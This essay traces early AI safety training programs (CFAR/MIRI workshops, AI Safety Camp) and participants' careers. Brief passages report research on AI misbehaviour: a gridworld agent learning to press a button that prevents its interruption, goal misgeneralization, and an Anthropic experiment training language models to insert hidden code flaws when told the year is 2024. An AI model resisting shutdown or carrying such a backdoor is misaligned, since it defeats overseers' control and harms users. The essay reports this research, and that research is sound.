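The participants already knew machine learning, and CFAR wanted them to think more carefully about the effects of AI. CFAR (2017) wrote in its December impact report that it had difficulty assessing how well this worked. It does not appear to have published a list of the participants or their later jobs. One participant wrote years later that he had left confused.

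In December 2016, Salamon announced in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would focus on AI safety. She wanted to find out how to make thinking work "even in domains as confusing as AI safety". One reader worried that an organization with this aim would put more pressure on people to accept that AI safety was important, when they should decide that for themselves. This worry applied more strongly to CFAR's next series for computer scientists, because the organization that helped run it was also hiring.

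### Four days in Bodega Bay

AIRCS workshops took place at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay. They were free, and the organizers paid for travel from anywhere in the world, according to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*.

The organizers gave the length as four days, four and a half, or five. One participant counted four days and five nights, so the differences probably come from how people counted the days of arrival and departure. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) gives the firmest figure for frequency, eight workshops in 2018. Other descriptions mention about nine a year, or one every two months, which was only a rough guide for applicants. CFAR put the usual size at about 15 participants, though the same participant remembered about 20.

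At nine workshops a year with 15 people each, AIRCS would have offered roughly 250 places by the end of 2019. Some went to returning participants, because the organizers also held a workshop for alumni who wanted to go further with the material.

In a review of its previous two years, CFAR (2019) reported that about half the curriculum was on reasoning and half on alignment. The alignment half covered forecasting, different views of where the technical problems lie, and possible research paths, including Paul Christiano's and MIRI's. Participants attended most classes in small groups, with long breaks for conversation.

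In one 70-minute session, Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who also recruited for the organization, compared computers with brains. For brains, he multiplied the number of neurons by how often they fire, and then by the number of living creatures. For computers, he multiplied the number of processors by their speed and took memory into account. By this comparison, existing supercomputers should have been able to simulate a human, and future ones should be able to simulate all of evolution. Nobody had done either, so Shlegeris asked the participants what was wrong with the argument.

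One participant answered that a simulation would also have to include the creatures' surroundings. He did not voice his more basic objection, that even with enough computing power, somebody would need a precise plan for writing the program. An exercise like this gives people practice in criticizing a forecast, but not in training a model or measuring what it does.

### Programmers for unpublished research

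MIRI had mostly looked for mathematicians until 2017, when it began new research projects that involved building software. In MIRI's *2018 update* (2018), Soares wrote that applicants needed neither a PhD nor a background in machine learning or research. MIRI wanted people as capable as the best programmers at Google, and it hoped to add ten research staff by the end of 2019. It invited people to AIRCS only if Shlegeris judged them "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar".

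The new recruits were still more like mathematicians than most programmers are. MIRI drew many of the participants from functional programming, a style that builds programs out of functions much like those in mathematics. Soares wrote that MIRI's programmers tended to be interested in formal logic, probability, and type theory. He looked forward to work with clear feedback, such as whether code "type-checks" (an automatic check that a program's parts fit together) or whether a proof exists. A machine learning experimentalist needs different feedback, such as how often a trained model fails on new data. Soares also said that MIRI was not particularly focused on deep neural networks.

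Soares gave several reasons for keeping most of the new results private:

- Ideas about how to align AI might also help others to build more powerful AI, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones would.
- Researchers reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to ask themselves whether each idea was safe to share.
- Explaining half-finished ideas to the public takes time away from research.

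He acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, and said MIRI would work to offset this. AIRCS was one way to do so, because MIRI's staff could spend four days with a programmer who had no published MIRI research to read. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, said in Axios's *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's policy was useful at least as an experiment, since others could learn from the consequences.

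MIRI paid the direct expenses of AIRCS and lent researchers to help run it. MIRI didn't publish the cost, but the workshops were one reason it spent just over $3.75 million in 2018 instead of the planned $2.8 million.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, a search for a practical way to build AI that did not rely on gradient descent, had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to new experiments.

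The last AIRCS workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020. The pandemic stopped them at first, but MIRI had also lost its reason to pay for them once it no longer needed staff for these projects. CFAR gave this as the main reason the series did not resume after vaccines became available.

### A job candidate's account

Arthur Milchior, a French computer scientist, attended AIRCS while applying for work at MIRI. He had been a postdoc in logic and automata theory and had programmed only occasionally. In February 2019, he saw a post by Shlegeris urging software engineers to apply. He took an online quiz and had two calls of an hour each. MIRI gave him a two-day programming test and paid him more for two hours of it than a doctoral student in France earned in a day. It also invited him to AIRCS before deciding whether to hire him.

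Milchior found the two roles hard to combine. In an exercise called circling, participants tried to put their present feelings into words, and he felt he had to be honest in front of people who might be assessing him. CFAR's instructors also asked everyone to practice on a personal problem. One of his biggest was that he needed a job, and the staff who helped him with it might have a say in whether he got one. He filled in the workshop's feedback form before he knew the result of his application. Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI would not take it further.

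Shlegeris replied that the workshop had made the difference. He thought Milchior was very capable, but had already guessed that Milchior did not know enough about AI safety to fit in at MIRI right away. The invitation was a gamble, and the workshop persuaded Shlegeris that his guess had been right. He agreed that the situation was awkward and believed he had warned Milchior about it. Milchior did not remember a warning and said it would have helped to know about the doubts beforehand.

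Salamon replied that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program for MIRI, and that CFAR hoped participants would go on to many kinds of work on AI safety. She also explained that she had been describing her own habit of not discussing AI safety with people who had not asked about it, which Milchior had taken as a rule. Milchior accepted that he had misunderstood some things during an intense few days. He had enjoyed the workshop overall and had written mainly for future applicants.

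Both sides agree that MIRI used the workshop to make a hiring decision and that Milchior left without knowing how he could help with alignment. A staff member had suggested that he read the AI Alignment Forum and write down any ideas he had. He also found the kind of disagreement that double crux is designed to uncover. After discussing with the staff why they expected human-level AI, he realized he was much more pessimistic than they were about the future of research. He doubted that companies or universities would pay for decades of work on fundamental discoveries. When he asked such questions, one MIRI staff member told him that he didn't really understand the risks.

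### Was CFAR a recruiting channel for MIRI?

In October 2021, a critic on LessWrong described CFAR as about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI and 40% something else. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. Another reader found her reply unhelpful because CFAR had hardly run any public programs since the pandemic began.

CFAR's role in recruiting for MIRI varied over time. A former staff member said that from 2015 to 2018 most of CFAR's programs and teaching had nothing to do with recruiting for MIRI. Exceptions included the summer fellows program, and CFAR also looked for promising people at its ordinary workshops. When Open Philanthropy gave CFAR a grant in 2016, it thought CFAR had improved little in two years, except possibly through the first summer program, which it understood had recruited relatively well for MIRI.

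A few CFAR staff started AIRCS as a largely independent project, but it soon became one of the organization's main activities. CFAR reported that it took about a third of staff time in 2018 and 2019. Together with the summer program, it made up about half of CFAR's workshop output over those two years. That share is a little less than the critic's 60%, and it includes people who went to other safety organizations. But CFAR also wrote that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI's research, and that anyone who saw little value in that research should think less of CFAR's impact too.

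### What participants did next

MIRI and CFAR published several counts of what AIRCS attendees went on to do. CFAR's *August newsletter* (2019) includes one from the middle of the workshop series.

| Source | Outcome | People | Cases in which AIRCS played a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, on participants from 2018 | Joined MIRI full-time | 1 | Not given |
| MIRI, on participants from 2018 | Internships at MIRI | 4 | Not given |
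| CFAR, August 2019 | New full-time jobs in AI safety | 8 | About half, according to the participants |
| CFAR, December 2019 | Jobs or internships in technical safety research | 12 | 9, in CFAR's judgment |
| CFAR, December 2019 | Hired by MIRI (overlaps with the row above) | 6 | Not given |

Twelve people out of roughly 250 places is about one in 20. More may have followed later, since CFAR's earlier programs had taken a couple of years to show results. By December 2019, three of the 12 had left their positions and were not working as alignment researchers.

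CFAR also looked at the 66 technical alignment researchers at five leading organizations, including MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind. It found that 38 had attended a workshop of some kind, and it believed that workshops had helped bring about at least 15 of their careers. Attendance alone proves little, because people who already cared about AI safety were more likely to attend. CFAR admitted that neither it nor the participants could say with much confidence what would have happened without the workshops.

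The best evidence on the workshops' effects comes from CFAR's 2017 report, which identified 159 of 894 alumni whose expected good effect on the world had increased partly because of CFAR. They included 15 people who had worked at or with MIRI, and 28 who had taken steps toward a technical career in AI safety but did not yet have a job or a record in the field. CFAR estimated that participants in its special AI programs gained about three times as much as participants in its ordinary workshops. But those programs also chose different people, and about half of all alumni had not answered CFAR's survey.

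CFAR then interviewed some of its most successful alumni and profiled 22. Twelve worked on AI safety. All 12 had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and it had already been a major focus for eight of them. CFAR had recognized most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived. This suggests that CFAR often chose people who were already moving toward the field and helped some of them commit to it.

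AIRCS may have persuaded more newcomers, because it admitted programmers with no previous interest in AI safety. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer whom MIRI hired in 2018, attended about eight to ten of the workshops, partly to learn which ways of talking about AI risk worked with computer scientists and mathematicians. CFAR believed the workshops also gave people technical education in alignment that was rare at the time, but it had less evidence for this than for the career changes.

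A four-day workshop, with half the time spent on reasoning, could introduce a programmer to alignment but could hardly teach them to do research on it. MIRI treated longer training as a separate step. In 2018 it hosted nine research interns for an average of about two and a half months, at a cost of about $170,000, and it gave a few people grants to study machine learning. Four AIRCS participants became interns that year, and most of their technical training would have come after the workshop.

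## The first AI Safety Camp, Gran Canaria, April 2018

In April 2018, two months after the first workshop for computer scientists, 21 people spent ten days on Gran Canaria doing research in small teams. Volunteers organized the camp, not MIRI or CFAR, although MIRI paid for part of it and two mentors from CFAR's workshops came to support the participants. The organizers had no jobs to offer. They wanted people to start a research project at once, with the skills they already had.

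### How the camp started

Linda Linsefors, who had a doctorate in theoretical physics and had studied AI safety online for about a year, wanted other people to do research with. In November 2017 Linsefors went to the Effective Altruism Global conference in London to look for what Linsefors later called a "multiplayer solution". Tom McGrath, a mathematics doctoral student at Imperial College London, overheard Linsefors describing a research retreat and wanted to hear more. Remmelt Ellen, Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson joined soon afterward, and the five had a working team within a week. Ellen managed operations for a Dutch effective altruism group, Schoots was a data scientist trained in pure mathematics, and Kristoffersson had led a project of 30 software engineers at Ericsson.

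The organizers planned the main camp for July 2018, in Berlin or the UK. Before that, they would run a small trial in April for 12 people in a rented apartment on Gran Canaria, where costs were low and they knew people who could help. But 32 people applied in February, most with strong applications, so the organizers booked a whole hostel and held the full camp three months early. In the rush they made expensive mistakes, such as not comparing enough venues. Most of the organizers were too exhausted afterward to lead a second camp, and some participants took over.

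The organizers did not try to persuade anyone that alignment was important, because they thought this would mix badly with research. They also provided no teachers. Each team needed enough knowledge among its members to do its project, though individual members could be new to research. In their February 2018 proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, the organizers wrote that the camp was not a full replacement for a PhD or a master's degree.

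### From application to research

The organizers invited all 32 applicants to an interview and accepted 25, but four of those accepted couldn't come. The acceptance rate was much higher than for MIRI's 2013 workshops, but a place at the camp also depended on finding a team. Participants proposed topics in agent foundations, machine learning safety, policy and strategy, or human values. Over a series of calls, they then formed five teams around the most popular ideas. The organizers were choosing people, topics and teams together, which worked but left applicants unsure of their status.

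The teams prepared online for about six weeks so they wouldn't have to spend the camp reading papers. The original plan was several months at five to ten hours a week. At that rate, six weeks would come to 30 to 60 hours per person, but each team decided how to use the time.

Participants had seven or eight days for research, with a day and a half off. They presented their ideas on the fourth day and their results on the tenth. In between, the organizers held sessions for teams that were stuck. In "research ducking", one participant explained a problem to another, as programmers sometimes explain a bug to a rubber duck. Some people found the sessions surprisingly useful, but the sessions took up hours that the teams wanted for their projects. The organizers recommended making them optional and moving them to the evening.

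### Why the organizers expected small projects

Teams had six weeks of part-time preparation and ten days together, which made it hard to start a new line of research. The organizers therefore expected most projects to follow closely from recent work, such as the open questions at the end of a published paper. Projects also had to allow progress in a short time, which ruled out most open-ended conceptual questions, and let several people work at once, for example by each testing a different solution to the same problem.

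They recognized that this favored extensions of existing work over new approaches. They accepted the tradeoff because the camp was partly meant to produce researchers, who could take on riskier projects later.

The main example in their proposal was an imagined team doing experimental work. The team tests several ways to make a program accept interruption, finds that it needs a new test environment, and gets tips from a DeepMind engineer on how to build one. It finishes a draft at the camp and submits it to a workshop at a major machine learning conference. The participants end up with public code that they can show to employers. One of the five real teams began in much the same way.

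### AI Safety Gridworlds

That team used the test environments that DeepMind had released in November 2017 with the paper *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each environment is a grid of at most ten by ten squares, in which a program called the agent moves one square at a time. In most of them, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point for every step, so it learns to take the shortest route.

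The researchers gave each environment a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers actually want. In five of the nine environments the two scores differ, as they do when a designer forgets something important. In the other four the scores are the same, but something else makes the task hard. In one of these, a lake of lava has moved since the agent's training. DeepMind (2017) reported that the agent, which had learned to avoid the lava in its old position, ran straight into it.

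The environment for side effects has a box in the agent's way. The agent can push the box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there for good. Suppose the direct route takes five steps and pushes the box into a corner, while a detour takes seven steps and leaves it where the agent can push it back. The hidden score subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner.

| Route | Visible score | Hidden score |
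|---|---|---|
| Direct, box in the corner | 50 − 5 = 45 | 45 − 10 = 35 |
| Detour, box still movable | 50 − 7 = 43 | 43 |

An agent that learns only from the visible score will take the direct route. The researchers trained agents with two well-known learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both agents moved the box irreversibly.

The two algorithms behaved differently in an environment with an off switch. To reach the goal, the agent has to cross a square that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by going out of its way to press a button. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow went straight to the goal despite the chance of being stopped, which is what the designers wanted.

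The researchers argued that it is fair to judge a program by a score it cannot see, because designers of real systems will often leave something out of the reward, and an algorithm could still have a general tendency to be careful. A programmer could easily write a rule about boxes that passes the box test, so the challenge is to find one method that works in many different environments.

The researchers discussed several such methods but did not test them on the box. They also pointed out that an agent penalized for any difference from a world in which it stood still might finish its task and then undo the result to lower the penalty. They suggested instead measuring how hard it would be to return to the starting state. The agent could then move the box freely as long as someone could move it back.

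These experiments were small. The researchers trained each agent for a million steps, 20 times per environment, using neural networks with two layers of 100 units. They also published the environments as free software, so a group of volunteers could realistically run similar tests without a laboratory's support.

### What the five teams did

Linsefors names four of the five teams. The table classifies their work based on what is known about it, but two of the teams are hard to categorize.

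| Team | Subject | Known result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Side effects in gridworlds | Blog post and software | Experiment |
| Safe AF | Learning programs in environments that react to how they make decisions | Conference paper, 2021 | Theory, with simulations |
| Bounded rationality | Probably agents with limited ability to reason | Further funding, no known publication | Probably theory |
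| Irrationality | Probably human irrationality | No known publication | Unclear |
| Fifth team | Not known | No known publication | Unclear |

Jessica Cooper, Karol Kubicki, Gavin Leech and McGrath made up the gridworld team. They wrote software for preventing side effects in gridworlds, published a post about it, and were preparing to submit their code to DeepMind's collection. Their work was close to what the organizers had imagined, except that it ended in a post instead of a paper. A later conference paper cited it.

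The irrationality team had five members and split in two because one of its topics was too small for all of them. The organizers afterward recommended teams of no more than four. Justin Shovelain also did about a quarter of the work at the camp for an essay on strategy, which he later published with Michael Aird. The essay is about whether it is good to make people and institutions more benevolent, intelligent or powerful.

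### The paper that took three and a half years

The Safe AF team consisted of Linsefors, James Bell, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse, who also began work on *Risks from Learned Optimization* that summer. The team's project led to *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, the only peer-reviewed paper known to have come from the first camp. The paper appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

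The paper is about situations where the outcome depends on how an agent tends to behave as well as on what it does. Suppose, for example, that a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days as an experiment. Other drivers don't know which days those are, and careful driving looks like a good choice. But once drivers know that the cars are always careful, they may start cutting them off, and careful driving works less well than it did in the experiment.

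Newcomb's problem, the puzzle of the two boxes that a summer fellow also wrote about in 2019, has the same structure. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes only the closed box, but not what it will do on a given occasion. The average rewards are

closed box only: 10p

both boxes: 5 + 10p

Taking both boxes is worth 5 more whatever p is. A program that learns the value of each action from experience will notice this and take both boxes more and more often. But its overall average is

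p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

which is highest when p is 1. If the program settles down, it will always take both boxes and get 5, when it could have had 10.

Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this for programs that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. If such a program settles on fixed probabilities, every action it still takes must be a best action given those probabilities. Philosophers call a choice like this ratifiable. They also showed that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment reacts smoothly to changes in the probabilities, but that a learning program may never reach it.

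In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death will wait in whichever city it predicts he will choose. Whichever city he usually chooses, the other is safer, so the only stable strategy is to choose each with equal probability. A common type of learning program can never settle on that strategy because it nearly always takes the action that currently looks better.

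The team also ran simulations. In an uneven version of the puzzle, programs that reduced their random choices slowly enough did find the stable probabilities. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning, programs kept switching between moves for longer and longer periods. The team suspected the programs would never settle but could not prove it.

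Writing these simulations takes some experimental skills, but they were mainly meant to illustrate theorems and suggest new ones. The conference lists Bell and colleagues' paper under both theory and reinforcement learning. By the time it appeared, Bell was at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Oesterheld at Duke and Skalse at Oxford, so a university or research institute could have supported much of the later work. The camp helped bring the team together and start the project, and the team thanked it in the paper.

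### Cost and results

The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 for each of the 21 participants, excluding some items the organizers paid for themselves. CFAR's 2016 workshop for machine learning researchers probably cost about $4,900 per person, but the camp's organizers worked unpaid. Donors gave €13,614: €3,223 from MIRI, €2,961 from the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the rest from private donors. The unspent money went toward the next camp.

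In their proposal, the organizers had set two main targets. Within six months of the camp, they wanted at least three draft papers that the research community considered promising. Within a year, they wanted at least three participants to have funding or a research job in AI safety or strategy.

Two months after the camp, Linsefors reported that it had already met the second target. The bounded rationality team had received money from Paul Christiano to continue its work. At least two participants had changed their career plans to work on AI safety, and another eight felt more motivated or confident about research. Many of the others were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they came, so the camp was less likely to change their plans. The organizers and participants reported all of this themselves, soon after an intense shared experience.

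The amount of Christiano's grant is not public. In *Funding for alignment research* (2017), Christiano had offered about $120,000 in total to independent researchers, normally at $10,000 a month for full-time work. He explained in *AI alignment topics* that he expected to fund topics outside the usual approaches in machine learning, or people with unusual backgrounds. If the team's money came from this offer, it went to a project that an ordinary academic funder might not have considered.

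The camp probably missed its first target. In June 2018 Linsefors thought the camp could still meet it, as one paper was in preparation and one team had funding. Only the Safe AF paper is known to have followed, and it appeared long after the deadline. However, the target was for promising drafts, and other teams may have written some without publishing them.

### Advice from senior researchers

The organizers had tried to ask for as little of the experts' time as possible. They wanted advisers to spend one or two sessions of a few hours on the project proposals, then about as much time on the drafts after the camp. When they asked around, they heard that researchers would probably agree to this but not to an ongoing commitment.

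Even getting advice from senior researchers was hard to arrange. Many were slow to answer, presumably because they were busy. If the organizers waited to write until the teams had chosen their topics, the answers might come too late, but if they wrote earlier, they would be asking people whose specialties turned out not to match those topics. They had no time to work out a better system, so the teams had to contact advisers themselves. Some teams got feedback on their proposals from researchers such as Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute.

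The second camp, near Prague in October 2018, had more time to prepare but did not fully solve the problem. One team received detailed comments from three advisers, but a member of another had expected more help from senior researchers. Participants rated the preparation period 3.3 out of 5 on average and the research days 4.5. Several wanted more structure before the camp, and one suggested requiring every team to write down a clear research question before people chose teams.

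### Later camps and machine learning

Later camps took place mostly online and lasted months. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes the fifth edition, in which six teams worked together for four months. The table counts the teams that built, trained or tested a learning system at each edition. For most editions it includes only teams with a known project or publication, and it leaves out the seventh edition, which has very few such teams. The numbers in the last column are minimums, because some projects are hard to judge from a title or a short description.

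| Edition | Teams counted | Machine learning experiments or software |
|---|---|---|
| First (April 2018) | 5 | At least 1 |
| Second (October 2018) | 8 | At least 3 |
| Third | 4 | At least 1 |
| Fourth | 4 | At least 2 |
| Fifth | 6 | At least 4 |
| Sixth | 7 | At least 1 |
| Eighth | 10 | At least 2 |
| Ninth | 16 | At least 5 |

The share of experimental projects seems to have risen until the fifth edition and then fallen sharply. It had only partly recovered by the ninth, in 2024, although machine learning had become far more important to AI safety. In the sixth edition, for example, teams wrote about memes, surveyed people's views and designed a role-playing game about an AI takeover. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* (Schimpf and Fluri), from the same edition, returned to the first gridworld team's subject but discussed the requirements a method should meet before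 it is used in the real world. Other researchers had already taken the experiments further. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved from toy gridworlds to large, randomly generated ones.

The camp did produce some high-quality experimental work. A team from the fifth edition trained agents that, once conditions changed, competently pursued a goal their designers had not intended. "Risks from Learned Optimization" had only argued that something like this could happen. The team's paper, "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning", appeared at the ICML conference in 2022. Teams at the ninth edition studied the inner workings of language models and ways to stop people from retraining them for harmful purposes.

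The organizers continued to accept many kinds of project. The tenth edition ran from January to April 2025 and led to published papers, resources for other researchers, and grants, according to *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025). The first project it lists was about expanding PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* advertised 27 projects for January to April 2026 and asked people to work ten hours a week on one of them. Applicants now joined an existing project instead of forming a team around their own ideas. Groundless, a group that led three of the tracks, offered mainly conceptual subjects, including whether AI would continue to "struggle to have integrity".

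Outside judgments of the camp are few and mixed. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) grants included $41,000 for it, about three times what donors had given for the first camp. But by 2023 the organizers were asking for donations because they had frozen their salaries, and in January 2024 they published another appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. One reader had heard from colleagues that the camp used to be good, but thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a sound reason for refusing to support it in its current form. A 2022 participant disagreed that MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with established researchers, could have done the same job. The participant pointed out that the camp was trying to work without such mentors because there were too few of them.

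## What participants went on to do

The early programs have a reputation for producing theorists and philosophers. Lists of names from three of the events allow a partial check of this: 35 people at MIRI's 2013 workshops, 17 at its April 2017 machine learning workshop, and 24 in Pace's collection of posts from the 2018 writing day. Five people appear on two of the lists, so there are 71 different people in total.

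### The count

The table sorts people by their main work since the event. People count as experimentalists if they spent a substantial period training or testing models, even if they later returned to theory. Anyone whose later work is unclear from public professional pages is listed as unknown.

| Main work since | 2013 workshops | April 2017 workshop | 2018 writing day | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
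| Theory | 8 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Machine learning experiments | 5 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Running organizations or programs, grantmaking | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Unknown | 19 | 11 | 17 | 46 |
| Total | 35 | 17 | 24 | 71 |

Of the 25 people whose work is known, 10 are counted as theorists and 11 as experimentalists. Three of the experimentalists have since gone back to theory, so a count by most recent work would give 13 theorists and eight experimentalists.

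Theorists could make up anywhere from 14% to 79% of the 71 participants, depending on how many of the 46 whose later work is unknown became theorists. The 19 from 2013 probably lean toward theory, since many were mathematicians or philosophers at universities when they came. The 2017 guests, who included students and software engineers, are harder to guess about.

*AI Watch*, Rice's public database of jobs in AI safety, lists employers for about half of the 2013 participants. But 8,928 of its 9,061 entries don't record a subject, and an employer's name often doesn't show whether someone proved theorems or trained models. Of the 17 people from the writing day whose later work is unknown, 11 signed with a pseudonym or a single name.

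The unknowns surely include people who left AI safety or never worked in it, but nobody can count them, because these records don't show whether someone left the field or just keeps no public page. Will Sawin, who came from Princeton in 2013, is a likely example. Rice also lists him at ETH Zurich's Institute for Theoretical Studies, so he probably carried on with mathematics.

Information about participants' earlier training is also incomplete. A count of doctorates exists for the 2013 participants, but MIRI's April 2017 roster lists a university for only seven of the 14 guests and doesn't include fields of study.

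### Where the experimentalists learned to experiment

Eight of the 11 experimentalists have a doctorate, counting Long Ouyang, who was a postdoc.

| Person | List | Doctorate | Likely source of experimental skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2013 | Statistical learning theory, Berkeley | OpenAI |
| Jacob Hilton | 2013 | Set theory, Leeds | OpenAI |
| Jan Leike | 2013 | Reinforcement learning theory, Australian National University | DeepMind |
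| Jacob Steinhardt | 2013 | Computer science, Stanford | Doctorate |
| Nisan Stiennon | 2013 and 2018 | Mathematics, Stanford | Google, then OpenAI |
| Lawrence Chan | 2017 | Began one at Berkeley | University and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2017 | Computer science, Berkeley | University, starting as an undergraduate |
| Long Ouyang | 2017 | Stanford, field not listed | Stanford or OpenAI |
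| Ethan Perez | 2017 | Computer science, New York University | Doctorate and internships |
| Evan Hubinger | 2018 | None | Software jobs, then Anthropic |
| Vladimir Mikulik | 2018 | Unknown | Unknown |

Steinhardt already had a Hertz Foundation fellowship, which pays for doctoral study, when he met with MIRI's researchers in April 2013. The foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists him as a 2012 fellow. He completed his PhD under Percy Liang and worked at OpenAI before becoming a professor at Berkeley, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025). He was one of Hendrycks's two doctoral advisers at Berkeley, so one MIRI participant did help to train another, but over several years at a university.

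Hendrycks attended the 2017 workshop as an undergraduate at the University of Chicago. Schmidt Sciences' *Dan Hendrycks* credits him with GELU, a formula that determines how strongly each unit in a neural network responds to its input, and with a standard baseline for detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. He and a coauthor had already posted experimental papers on both in 2016. GELU later became the default in most leading models, including GPT-3.

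Perez came to the same workshop from Rice University. 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez* traces his interest in AI safety to the 80,000 Hours website, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and a proposal to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. The profile doesn't mention MIRI, though 80,000 Hours has reason to emphasize its own role. Perez took an internship at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and considered leaving to start a robotics company. After a last-minute call with an 80,000 Hours adviser, he decided to get more research experience and a PhD instead. During his training he also spent time at DeepMind, Facebook, Uber and Google, according to FAR.AI's profile *Ethan Perez*. He joined Anthropic in 2022.

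Chan was a student at the University of Pennsylvania in 2017 and did research there on using machine learning to help forecasters. METR's page *Lawrence Chan* lists later doctoral study at Berkeley and work at Redwood Research on adversarial training and the inner workings of neural networks.

### From logic workshops to ChatGPT

Leike, Hilton, Christiano and Stiennon had doctorates in mathematics or theory and probably learned to run experiments at Google, DeepMind or OpenAI. Their careers are evidence against the idea that the workshops' style of work kept people doing theory.

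Leike attended the Oxford workshop in November 2013 as a student from Freiburg, then did his PhD in Australia. According to MATS's *Jan Leike*, his PhD was in reinforcement learning theory, and he built early versions of training from human feedback at DeepMind. While there, he told 80,000 Hours in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* that DeepMind's safety team wanted people with "a machine learning PhD or equivalent experience". He advised students to publish a paper before applying for a PhD and to find a supervisor with plenty of time for them. He later worked on the alignment of ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI, and in 2024 he moved to Anthropic, where he co-leads a research team.

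Hilton, who was also at the Oxford workshop, attended a workshop on logical uncertainty in 2015. His background is in pure mathematics, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. Stiennon finished a doctorate in algebraic topology in 2013, attended several MIRI workshops, and worked on machine learning for YouTube's recommendations from 2014 to 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Nisan Stiennon*. He then joined OpenAI, where he trained language models to summarize articles and whole books.

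Christiano had led the 2017 research on learning from human preferences, as METR's *Paul Christiano* notes, and ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. Many of his coauthors were former MIRI participants. The dblp bibliography *Nisan Stiennon* shows that three of the nine people who wrote the 2020 paper on summaries had attended MIRI workshops, as had four of the seven who wrote the 2021 paper on books.

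Four of the 20 authors of Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, had also been to a workshop: Ouyang, Hilton, Christiano and Leike. The paper describes InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. People wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. People then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Such a model gives each answer a score r, and treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

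P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that a person will prefer A about 73% of the time. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

This work had little in common with the logic workshops. Hilton and two colleagues later measured what happens when a system is trained too hard to maximize a score that only approximates what people want. Participants in MIRI's 2016 workshops had discussed the same problem, known as Goodhart's law, mainly as a question of definitions. In 2022 Hilton also published a deep learning curriculum for people who wanted to work on aligning language models.

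The workshops may also have mattered by introducing future colleagues to one another. Christiano and Stiennon attended three of the same workshops in 2013 and 2014, years before they worked together at OpenAI. Hilton and Leike had met at Oxford. None of their biographies says that these meetings led to a job, and people with such similar interests might have found each other anyway.

### From the summer program to experiments

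Of the participants' careers, Hubinger's is the most closely connected to one of the programs. He had programmed since middle school and had worked as a software engineer at Google, Yelp and Ripple before he came to MIRI. He found the question and the coauthors for "Risks from Learned Optimization" at the 2018 summer program, but his later research at MIRI was still theoretical rather than experimental.

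He later moved to Anthropic, where he leads a team that stress-tests alignment methods. MATS's *AI Evaluations* lists both empirical and theoretical work. In one experiment, Hubinger, Perez and others trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with hidden flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. The experiment tested whether such behavior would survive further training, not how it might arise, which was the subject of "Risks from Learned Optimization".

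Mikulik, who also co-wrote the paper, turned to experiments too. The publication list *Vladimir Mikulik* includes a 2023 study of how language models compensate when researchers disable one of their parts. It also includes Tracr, a tool that turns a human-written program into the parameters of a neural network, so that researchers can test interpretation methods on a network they already understand. The list doesn't show where he learned to do this work.

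### Careers that fit the reputation

Eight of the ten theorists worked on MIRI's staff. The other two were Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute on how an AI could learn human values, and Joar Skalse, who went on to Oxford. The number of known theorists therefore partly reflects whom MIRI hired. Some of the eight, such as Yudkowsky and Abram Demski, worked on MIRI's research problems before their first workshop.

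The formal philosophers are less well documented. Kenny Easwaran came to the September 2013 workshop from the University of Southern California, and Gregory Wheeler and Catrin Campbell-Moore came to Oxford that November from LMU Munich. The table lists all three as unknown. If they stayed in philosophy, the number of theorists rises from 10 to 13, but they were already working in the subject before attending a week-long workshop.

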